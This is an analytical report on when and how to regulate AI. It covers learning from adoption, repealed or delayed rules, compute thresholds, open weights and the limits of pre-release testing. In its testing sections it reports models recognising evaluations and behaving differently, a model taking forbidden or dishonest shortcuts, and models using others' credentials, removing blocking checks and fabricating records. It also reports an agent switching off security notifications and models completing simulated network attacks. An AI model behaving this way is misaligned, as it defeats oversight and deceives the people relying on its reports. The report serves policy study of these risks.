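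*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) argues that slow adoption of AI also slows learning about its harms if those harms appear only when people use it. Gans therefore questions the assumption that society learns about harm simply because time passes. In Gans's model, a regulator chooses how widely people use AI in one period and can adjust this in the next. The more people use it, the more likely the regulator is to discover any harm.

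Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, does damage of 4 if it is harmful, and that the regulator values the next period at 90% of this one. Without any learning, the regulator should allow AI only if the probability of harm, *p*, is below 25%. If full use reveals the truth and the regulator can then stop, the expected value of allowing it is

1 − 4*p* + 0.9 × (1 − *p*) = 1.9 − 4.9*p*,

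which is positive whenever *p* is below about 39%. A regulator who expects AI to do more harm than good in the first period may therefore still allow it, in order to find out.

If the regulator cannot undo adoption, the prospect of learning more can lead it to allow either less or more use at first, depending on how likely it thinks harm is. In this example, with a 20% chance of harm, it should begin with about 69% of full use, whereas it would allow full use if it expected to learn nothing. With a 26% chance, it should begin with about 47%, whereas it would otherwise allow none.

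The two papers therefore differ mainly on how society learns and partly on what it can undo. On AI in schools, Acemoglu and Lensman worry that schools may be unable to remove chatbots even after finding that they harm learning. Gans observes that we cannot learn in a laboratory how students will adapt over several years, since AI may discourage some students but also give them personal tuition. Both concerns seem justified, and they suggest trying AI first in a few schools that can stop using it. Acemoglu and Lensman list experiments in a few sectors as further work.

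The answer may also depend on the harm. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, not human extinction. It would make no sense to release a model widely to learn whether it helps terrorists make a pandemic virus, because evaluators can study much of that question in advance and a bad result would be disastrous. But no test before release could have revealed how AI would affect young workers' jobs.

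Neither paper supports letting companies set the pace. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt the technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage it causes. They suggest taxes that vary by industry, or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous uses until the risk looks low enough.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning from use with learning from the passage of time. They recommend a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator raises as favourable evidence arrives. The company may know more than the regulator, but it also gains more from success or suffers less from harm than society does. The cap stops the company from going too fast but lets it go slower, which it would probably do only for a reason that society would share. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a cap gives the best guaranteed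 result whatever the company privately learns. The guarantee concerns the worst case, not regret, and the regulator still needs its own estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful.

A delay helps only if researchers use the time to make models safer, and nobody knows how quickly they can do so. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a slower pace can even increase one kind of risk, because people are exposed to each dangerous model for longer.

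In Gan's scenario, a regulator caps the monthly risk of catastrophe and promises that no advance will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival cannot catch up. Without new safety research, the final model would carry 57 times the permitted risk, so researchers must halve the risk almost six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all of a company's computing power, they need about 17 of the 30 months available. If their research were less than 57% as productive, no policy could meet both limits.

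One policy that keeps them leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Under that policy, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two. They lose only 4.1% under another policy, if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes. These figures rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that favours a joint pause. They show how the quantities are related but are not measurements. None of the four papers uses data to estimate how harmful AI is.

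### Rules that governments revoked or delayed

Bengio and colleagues warn that early action may entrench measures that do not work. So far, though, governments have often found it easy to undo AI rules. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation requiring regular reports but had not finalized it.

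The European Union has delayed the AI Act's stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, which Acemoglu and Lensman had cited as an approach their results support. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Companies now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices, the date moved by a year, to August 2028.

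Negotiators had agreed on the delay in May so that the technical standards companies needed to comply would be ready first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The delay shows a practical problem with acting early, since legislators had set a date for duties before anyone had worked out in detail how to fulfil them. But the duties of general-purpose model developers stayed in place, and the same amendment added two new bans, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

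These cases give less reason to fear that a bad AI rule will last forever, but all the rules were new. Older rules may be harder to remove, because companies that have paid to comply may want their competitors to do the same. Undoing a rule also doesn't return what people have already spent on it, such as the legal fees of a company that prepared for the August 2026 date before it was moved.

Easy repeal is a problem for supporters of early action too. In the worked example, suppose the government pays 40 for the safeguard and the next government repeals it before the danger arrives. The expected cost is then 40 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 140, compared with 100 for never acting. If the chance of such a repeal is 50%, acting now has an expected cost of 100, the same as doing nothing.

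### Thresholds on training computation

A provisional number can evidently become entrenched even when the rule that introduced it does not. Biden's order used the 10²⁶ figure provisionally, until the Commerce Department could define better technical conditions. The figure outlasted the order. California's legislators put it into SB 1047 and, after Newsom vetoed that bill, into SB 53.

Legislators like thresholds based on training compute because developers can calculate the compute in advance and inspectors can roughly check it. If 20,000 chips each carry out 400 trillion useful operations a second, they reach 10²⁶ operations after about 145 days. A regulator can therefore identify a large training run from the number of chips and how long they run, before anyone can test the finished model.

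Training computation was a better guide to ability when developers improved their models mainly by making them larger. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training. These include letting a model work through intermediate steps before it answers, which has brought especially large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. SB 53's threshold includes the computation used in later rounds of training, but not the computation a model uses to answer.

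Suppose one company trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and has it answer at once, while another uses 8 × 10²⁵ and lets its model reason for an hour. The second model may solve harder problems, but SB 53 covers only the first company. Legislators could not easily fix this by adding the two kinds of computation together, because training happens before release, and a customer can later spend one dollar or a thousand on a single question.

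More efficient training can also bring capable models below regulatory thresholds. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. It will be just as capable, but far below California's threshold and barely above the EU's. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) concludes that rules based only on the scale of training are likely to be incomplete.

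Casper and colleagues defend thresholds for process rules partly because covering a harmless model does little damage. Missing a dangerous one can do more damage. In the worked example, disclosure reduced the share of missed dangers from 50% to 10%. If the threshold leaves out half of the dangerous models, 30% of dangers are missed overall, and the expected cost rises from 36.6 to 51.8. That is still lower than with no disclosure, so an imperfect threshold can be worth using while legislators look for a better one.

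The EU has made its threshold fairly easy to correct. The European Commission can change the number without a new law, and can also apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold. In California, a state department must recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### Weights that no one can recall

A government can repeal a rule, but no one can withdraw a model's weights once others have copied them. The weights are a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's knowledge. They can also train it further to stop it refusing dangerous requests. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it.

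Even near-perfect cooperation would not remove a model from circulation once people have downloaded it. If 10,000 people download a model and 99.9% of them delete it when asked, ten copies remain, and anyone who has one can make thousands more.

A developer can keep its options open by first offering the model only on its own computers. It can then switch the model off if serious problems appear, as Anthropic did in June 2026, or publish the weights later if none do. As in the forest example, the delay is worthwhile if people learn enough from the hosted version to affect the decision. It is much less useful if another developer has already published a similar model, because the developer can no longer keep that ability out of circulation.

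The permanence also has advantages. Anthropic's customers lost access to their models in June because a government objected, but no government could have cut off people who had downloaded the weights to their own machines. A researcher can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. These benefits should be weighed, though they do not make a dangerous release easier to undo.

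Companies can also come to depend on a model so heavily that they struggle to replace it. The Republican chairs of two US House committees raised this concern in a 20 November 2026 report, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

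The chairs recommended keeping such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American open models as an alternative. This is an argument for acting early to preserve an option. If replacing the models takes three years, a government that waits for proof of sabotage will remain exposed for three years after getting it.

Replacement time probably varies widely. A company that uses a model to summarise emails may be able to switch in an afternoon, while one that has trained the model on its own data and built products around it has to repeat much of that work. A ban also has immediate drawbacks, since companies would have to pay more or accept a model that suits them less well. Limiting the ban to sensitive uses reduces these drawbacks and resembles Acemoglu and Lensman's proposal to delay adoption where the damage would be greatest.

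### Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

Legislators can make a rule easier to undo by giving it a sunset clause, under which it lapses on a fixed date unless supporters win a new vote to keep it. Alternatively, they can schedule a review, which leaves the rule in force unless opponents win a vote to remove it.

In the worked example, suppose that half of the safeguard's cost falls after a review, and that the government drops the safeguard if the evidence suggests the model is harmless. Suppose also that no harm occurs before the review. With perfect evidence, the expected cost of acting now falls from 60 to

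0.1 × 240 + 0.9 × 20 = 42.

A government can act on weaker evidence if it can stop paying once it learns that it was wrong. Where late action would prevent only 30% of the harm, the probability needed to justify acting now falls from 7.4% to about 3.8%.

But if the evidence at the review misses half of real dangers, the government will often drop a safeguard it needs. The expected cost then rises to 81, higher than the cost of keeping the safeguard permanently. The review is worth having only if the evidence misses fewer than about 23% of real dangers. Disclosure that costs 5 and reduces misses to 10% brings the total to 54.8, slightly below the cost of a permanent safeguard. A sunset clause therefore works best in a law that also requires developers to produce the evidence legislators will need when it expires.

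A rule can also lapse for reasons that have nothing to do with evidence. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share information about cyber threats by protecting them from lawsuits when they do. It expired on 30 September 2025 because of an unrelated budget dispute, and Congress did not restore it until November.

Scheduled reviews avoid that danger, but they have to be frequent enough. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires a general evaluation by August 2029 and every four years after that, with yearly checks on some of its lists. Xavier recommends that public bodies review their own AI controls every three or six months, considering incidents, near misses and changes to the models. Xavier has not tested this proposal, and a legislature could hardly rewrite a statute so often. Instead, the statute could set the aims and limits of a regulator's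 power, and the regulator could adjust thresholds and tests within them. Companies would then be less certain what the rules will require by the time they finish a model.

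## How much tests before release can show

A regulator that is allowed to adjust its own tests still has to know how much a test result can show. Bengio and colleagues report that companies and governments already rely partly on evaluations for highly consequential decisions about releasing models. Testing before release is appealing because the developer can still change the model or hold it back. But nobody can yet observe what the public will do with the model, so officials have to infer that from the tests.

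### Five kinds of test

| Kind | What testers do | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Give every model the same fixed tasks and score the answers | School mathematics problems with one correct answer each | Covers only the chosen tasks |
| Expert red-teaming | Search for dangerous or unexpected behaviour, adapting to what they find | A security expert tries to get working attack code | Depends on the experts, their time and their access |
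| Agent task | Let the model use tools over many steps | An attack on a simulated network, scored by milestones | Leaves out much of the real setting |
| Safeguard test | Try to get past refusals and filters | Hired testers look for jailbreaks | Criminals may later find what the testers missed |
| Field test | Watch the system at work in a real organisation | A hospital tries out an assistant on one ward | Real people bear the mistakes |

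Benchmarks are easy to repeat, so they suit comparisons between models. Red-teamers can follow up anything that looks promising, so they can find problems that a fixed list of questions would miss. But two teams may reach different results on the same model. Bengio and colleagues note that the results can depend on who is on the team, what instructions it has, how many rounds of attack it runs and what tools the model can use. Field tests come closest to real use, but they can't be used to find out whether a model helps terrorists.

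### From a score to a decision

Suppose a rule bars the release of any model that could break into a small company's network without human help. A developer gives its model 100 hacking exercises, and it solves 30. The threshold for barring a model is 50, so an official approves the release.

The official has assumed that the exercises resemble real break-ins, and that the model had as much time and as many tools as a criminal would give it. The official has also assumed that the model behaves the same way outside the test, and that 100 exercises are enough to reveal the failures that matter. Someone also had to choose 50, rather than 20, as the point where a model becomes dangerous. Even if all of this is right, the result describes the model and doesn't show how much harm criminals will do with it.

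In a case described by Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. These models' benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so an official who saw only the scores would have missed the problem.

### Validity

A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well the makers of 445 language-model benchmarks had established that their benchmarks were valid. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, filtered them by keyword and with the help of a language model, and had 29 experts assess the benchmarks in the remaining papers using the same questionnaire.

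Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. People disagree about what counts as "harmlessness", for example, so two tests of it may measure different things.

The choice of questions can also mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with on paper. A model's good score on that exam doesn't predict how well it will handle larger numbers.

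Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose one model solves 52 of 100 hacking exercises and another solves 48. The standard error of the difference is about seven points, so chance could easily explain the four-point gap. An official who blocks models that score above a cutoff of 50 would still block the first and approve the second.

These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement, and pairs of reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately. The review covers published academic benchmarks, not the private tests that developers now use to check for dangerous abilities. It gives officials a reason to ask how a test's makers checked its validity, but not to assume that every test is invalid.

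### Elicitation

A model can fail a valid test just because it runs out of computing time. Evaluators often limit this time in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute measured how much these limits matter. They gave six frontier models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly.

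| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks done by typing commands) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
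| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Extra tokens clearly help with some tasks but barely help with others. On HealthBench, the models gained almost nothing from a token limit more than 600 times the usual one. The estimates of the two large gains are imprecise because the gains varied widely and the FrontierMath test had only 12 problems.

Feedback also mattered on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models gained 15.5 points when they learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they did not. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, so a test without feedback may understate how much a model can help them. But McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the submitted answers was correct, which overstates how useful a model would be to someone who cannot tell which answer to trust.

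In earlier data from hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at a limit of 50 million tokens, so the exercises did not measure the most these models could do. Newer models generally made better use of large limits, so evaluators who keep the limit fixed may underestimate ability by more with each generation.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of computing budgets. The hypothetical hacking rule must therefore specify how many tokens the model may use to solve 50 of the 100 exercises. That limit depends on whether legislators are worried about a teenager with $100 or a foreign intelligence service.

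### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score about the same and near the highest level anyone has reached. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 text benchmarks. For each one, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap. Calling the result *R*, they calculated an index of saturation,

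*S* = exp(−*R*²),

which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. They rated saturation as high or very high when *S* was at least 0.7, which means that the gap was less than about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 met this standard.

The number of benchmarks that count as saturated depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated the error. To stop the largest tests from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions, so a test with 10,000 questions counted as having 100. If the best model scores 92% on such a test and the fifth scores 90%, the saturation index is 0.78, which counts as high. With all 10,000 questions counted, it is practically zero. When they used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though their ranking remained similar. The study is therefore better evidence of how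 benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

Larger tests and tests written by experts tended to be less saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

A saturated test, on which new models get nearly full marks, isn't necessarily flawed, because the models may have mastered the task. The implications for policy depend on what the test measures. If every new model gets nearly full marks on a test of dangerous knowledge, developers can no longer use that test to show that a model is safe, and need a harder one. On a safety test, near-perfect scores can hide large differences. A model that refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests answers ten times as many of them as one that refuses 99.99%, but both scores round to 100%.

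### Models that recognise tests

Frontier models can often tell a test from real use, as testers found with OpenAI's Astra. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. At each of the three companies whose closed models they compared, the newest model did best.

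Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results show what models can recognise when prompted, but not whether they notice tests unprompted or behave differently when they do.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published on 3 November 2026, that compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real sessions with OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, so the test made them look less safe than they were.

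The models' written reasoning suggests why. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they wrongly concluded that it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen cautioned that they could match the test to real sessions only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

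A smaller experiment points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden or dishonest shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in 7% when the instructions began by saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same change made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% without the extra line and 53% with it). The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The extra line may also have worked as a hint to behave well, which is different from a model recognising a test on its own.

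*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs that recognising a test had influenced a choice in 43% of its audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. But cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without this information, an official who reads the audit cannot tell whether to raise or lower an estimate of the risk.

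Test recognition also makes it harder to compare generations of models. If a new model does better on a safety test than its predecessor, it may be safer or just better at recognising the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of test awareness the researchers measured. Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is.

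Developers are trying to make tests more realistic. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on records of real work inside the company, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic also intends to maintain safety arguments that do not rely on these tests. OpenAI warns that a test realistic enough for one generation of models may not be realistic enough for the next, so evaluators will have to keep rebuilding their tests.

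### The statistics of rare failure

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a failure that happens rarely. Suppose a model fails in a proportion *p* of its uses, and testers try *n* of those uses, chosen independently and at random. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably possible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

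Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper bound, so the true rate may be much lower or even zero.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

If a model fails once in 100,000 uses, testers who run 10,000 tests have less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure. Whether such a rare failure matters depends on its consequences. A company could probably tolerate ten bad restaurant recommendations a day, but not ten deleted customer databases.

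Real tests usually support weaker conclusions than the table suggests. If testers write 300 variations on ten questions, they may learn little more than they would from ten tests. If their grading method misses half the failures, the upper bound doubles. And attackers look for requests that make the model fail, rather than choosing them at random.

Red-teamers search where failures are likely, so they can find in an afternoon a failure that random testing might take months to reveal. But for the same reason, they cannot easily estimate how often ordinary users will encounter it.

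Average scores can also hide rare failures. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average score is high. If a company runs an agent 1,000 times a day and it succeeds 98% of the time, it will still fail about 20 times daily.

### Positive and negative results

If testers see a model break into a realistic network, they know that it can. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have had too few tokens, had the wrong tools, or held back. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, particularly when the team had limited access or resources.

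A single confirmed case shows that a model sometimes behaves badly, but no number of clean audits can show that it never will. OpenAI uses AI agents to audit its models, and Infobae reports that these agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records.

Positive results can be wrong too. A model may have memorised the answers, or the task may be much easier than the real one, as with developers' biology questions. Bayes' rule shows how much these differences matter. Suppose officials initially see a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and take three hypothetical tests:

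| Test | Flags a model that has the ability | Flags a model that lacks it | Chance of the ability after a positive result | Chance after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic task, little elicitation | 60% | 2% | 88% | 9% |
| Realistic task, thorough elicitation | 95% | 2% | 92% | 1% |
| Easier substitute, thorough elicitation | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |

When testers do little elicitation, a positive result on the realistic task is nearly conclusive, but a negative one only halves the officials' concern. Thorough elicitation makes a negative result informative, even when the task is only an easier substitute.

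### Laws that rely on tests

Legislators can therefore attach duties to a positive result with some confidence, such as a duty to strengthen safeguards once a model completes a realistic attack. They should be more careful about treating a negative result as permission to release a model, or as a defence in court if the model later does harm. If they do treat it in either way, the law should at least specify the test's computing budget, tools, number of attempts and margin of error.

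A precautionary law that lets a regulator approve only models shown to be safe, such as the proposed MONITOR Act, would depend largely on negative test results, which are the hardest to make convincing. If-then commitments also depend on negative results whenever a developer has to rule out a danger to avoid adding a safeguard. A rule that takes effect after a positive result is easier to apply, but it will miss any danger that the tests miss.

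A law that attaches expensive duties to a positive result also gives developers a reason to test half-heartedly, so regulators would have to treat a weak test as no test. Developers might also train their models to do well on whichever benchmark the law names. Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing benchmarks regularly, rotating hidden questions and deciding in advance when to retire a test. The need for such updates is another reason to let a regulator choose the tests. Bommasani and colleagues similarly want governments to be able to change both a threshold's value and the measure it uses.

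A test result can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. If someone gives an old model better tools or more computing time, it may pass a test that it failed a year earlier. A law could therefore require developers to repeat important tests, though developers of an open-weight model couldn't recall the copies after a bad result.

### The defence of testing and plans to improve it

Even a weak test can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, and evaluators can run the same test on successive models to notice when one gets worse. Without test results, officials would still have to decide about each model, using the amount of training computation, the developer's assurances or a guess. Several of the tests' weaknesses have known remedies, such as larger tests, bigger token limits and published margins of error, but there is no such remedy yet for models recognizing that they are being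 tested.

Tiedrich (2026) argues in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* that better evaluations would let policymakers decide faster and with more confidence. The roadmap appeared on the OECD's policy blog on 31 July and gives Tiedrich's views, not the OECD's. Tiedrich expects better evaluations to increase trust in AI, improve its security, and possibly make it cheaper to operate. That saving is uncertain, because thorough testing takes a lot of computing time. Countries could benefit from better evaluations whether testing is compulsory or voluntary, so governments that disagree about regulation can still cooperate on evaluation. Tiedrich sees an emerging consensus that the evaluation gap needs closing and cites the *International AI Safety Report*, which is not entirely independent support because Tiedrich was a senior adviser to the report.

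Common reporting standards would make it easier to judge results. The Hiroshima AI Process's voluntary reporting framework, which the OECD simplified in May 2026 partly so that smaller companies could take part, is meant to produce comparable information about companies' AI practices. More than 50 companies had pledged to complete it, according to IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). But it invites companies to update their reports only once a year, by which time a frontier developer may have released several models. Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for benchmark designers, which could help standard-setters decide what a test report should contain.

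Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal activity produces its answers, may eventually help researchers deal with models recognising tests. A model that behaves well during a test might still show internal signs of having recognised the test, and Anthropic used such signs to arrive at its 43% figure. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered these signs and changed the model's safety-related behaviour, which suggests that the signs influence it. But Bengio and colleagues caution that interpretability methods rely on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead. According to Business Standard, Anthropic acknowledges that its measurements of test recognition are imperfect, so its models may recognise tests more often than the company can detect.

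Evaluators can also keep testing after release, when they may see failures that they would probably not have anticipated. In one case inside OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and switched them off.

Real use also provides far more cases than a laboratory can. If a developer limits a model to 10,000 uses a day, it will have 300,000 uses to study after a month. That gives it a 95% chance of encountering a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses, though it still needs a reliable way to recognise the failure in its records. A limited release is a poor way to find failures so severe that even one would be unacceptable. Developers also cannot observe how people use open-weight models on their own computers.

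## How much warning tests and forecasts have given

An imperfect test can still be useful if it gives people time to prepare. How much time they have had depends partly on when someone forecast a harm, when tests pointed to it, when it appeared, and when policymakers responded. The record is most complete for cyberattacks.

### Cyberattacks in the laboratory

In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that AI would make network break-ins more frequent and more damaging through 2027. It expected attackers to improve their existing methods rather than find new ones, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. It also thought it highly likely that AI tools would give more states and criminals the means to break into networks.

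Six months later, Anthropic reported stopping what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) wrote in Fortune. No model had yet got all the way through the simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses for testing. An official waiting for that result would have had no warning of the attack. People did part of the work in the attack, so the model had less to do than in the test.

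The first model completed a test network in April 2026. The network, called "The Last Ones", requires an attack of 32 steps, from looking around to taking full control, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model finished it in three of ten attempts. Later results came quickly:

| AISI report | Model | Network | Completed attempts |
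|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower (industrial equipment) | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
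| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The first two networks were small and had no active defences. Zero Energy has much stronger security and no deliberate way in, so the two Astra models had to work out their own attack. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168.

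AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's staff underestimated these models even though few people had followed them more closely.

Earlier estimates also understated how quickly AI cyber capabilities were improving. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said this length was doubling roughly every eight months (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). By February 2026, AISI's internal estimate was 4.7 months. AISI published that figure in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability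 advancing?*, but two newer models had already exceeded the trend by then. Anyone who planned around the December figure would have expected tasks to become 2.8 times as long in a year, rather than the 5.9 times implied by the February estimate.

The tasks were also becoming too easy. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take eight hours or more. AISI could still tell that models were improving, but not by how much.

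AISI obtained the December result with the models' safeguards switched off and with no person or AI responding to the attack. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though it gave them no passwords. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and Haigh thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies unaided.

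### Cyberattacks in the world

From September 2026 the NCSC saw a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents. The rise coincided with the appearance of free tools such as Artex and Cairn, which direct a group of AI agents to probe a network, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. Security professionals designed such tools to test their own defences, but criminals combined them with cheap open-weight models or illicitly resold access to closed ones.

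In Japan, companies must report leaks of personal data to a privacy regulator within three to five days of discovering them. The regulator received reports of 2,094 breaches by unauthorised access between 1 April and 16 October, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year, according to *Double Trouble*, an article on the news site Nippon.com. Reports rose from about 10 a day in September (303 in total) to about 52 a day in the first 16 days of October (830 in total), according to Elbalad News' *تصاعد في الهجمات السيبرانية يطال بيانات شخصية لنحو 260 مليون شخص*.

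Some of the increase may come from one attack producing many reports. An attack on the cloud company IDC Frontier disabled services for 495 clients, according to The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*. Even if all 495 had reported a leak in those 16 days, the other 335 reports would still average about 21 a day, twice September's rate. The increase seems real, but AI's share of it is unknown. Experts think AI helped in many of the attacks, but available reporting does not establish that it was responsible for every one, according to NDTV Profit's *Millions Of Records, Dozens Of Companies*.

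The timing of the test results and the attacks is consistent with a causal link but does not establish one. In mid-2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, open models as good as the one that completed the first network in April would have appeared between August and November, when attacks rose. But AISI warned that its finding could not be used to predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's large improvement.

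The attackers' methods are better evidence, and they suggest a weaker link. The NCSC found that the attackers mostly exploited default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and similar basic weaknesses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Trying a list of common passwords on thousands of companies doesn't require a model that can do 20 hours of expert work. AISI's first networks also tested a different part of an attack, since the model started with access, while attackers mostly use the new tools to get in. The low price of agents and their ability to run nonstop may therefore have mattered more than the abilities AISI was measuring.

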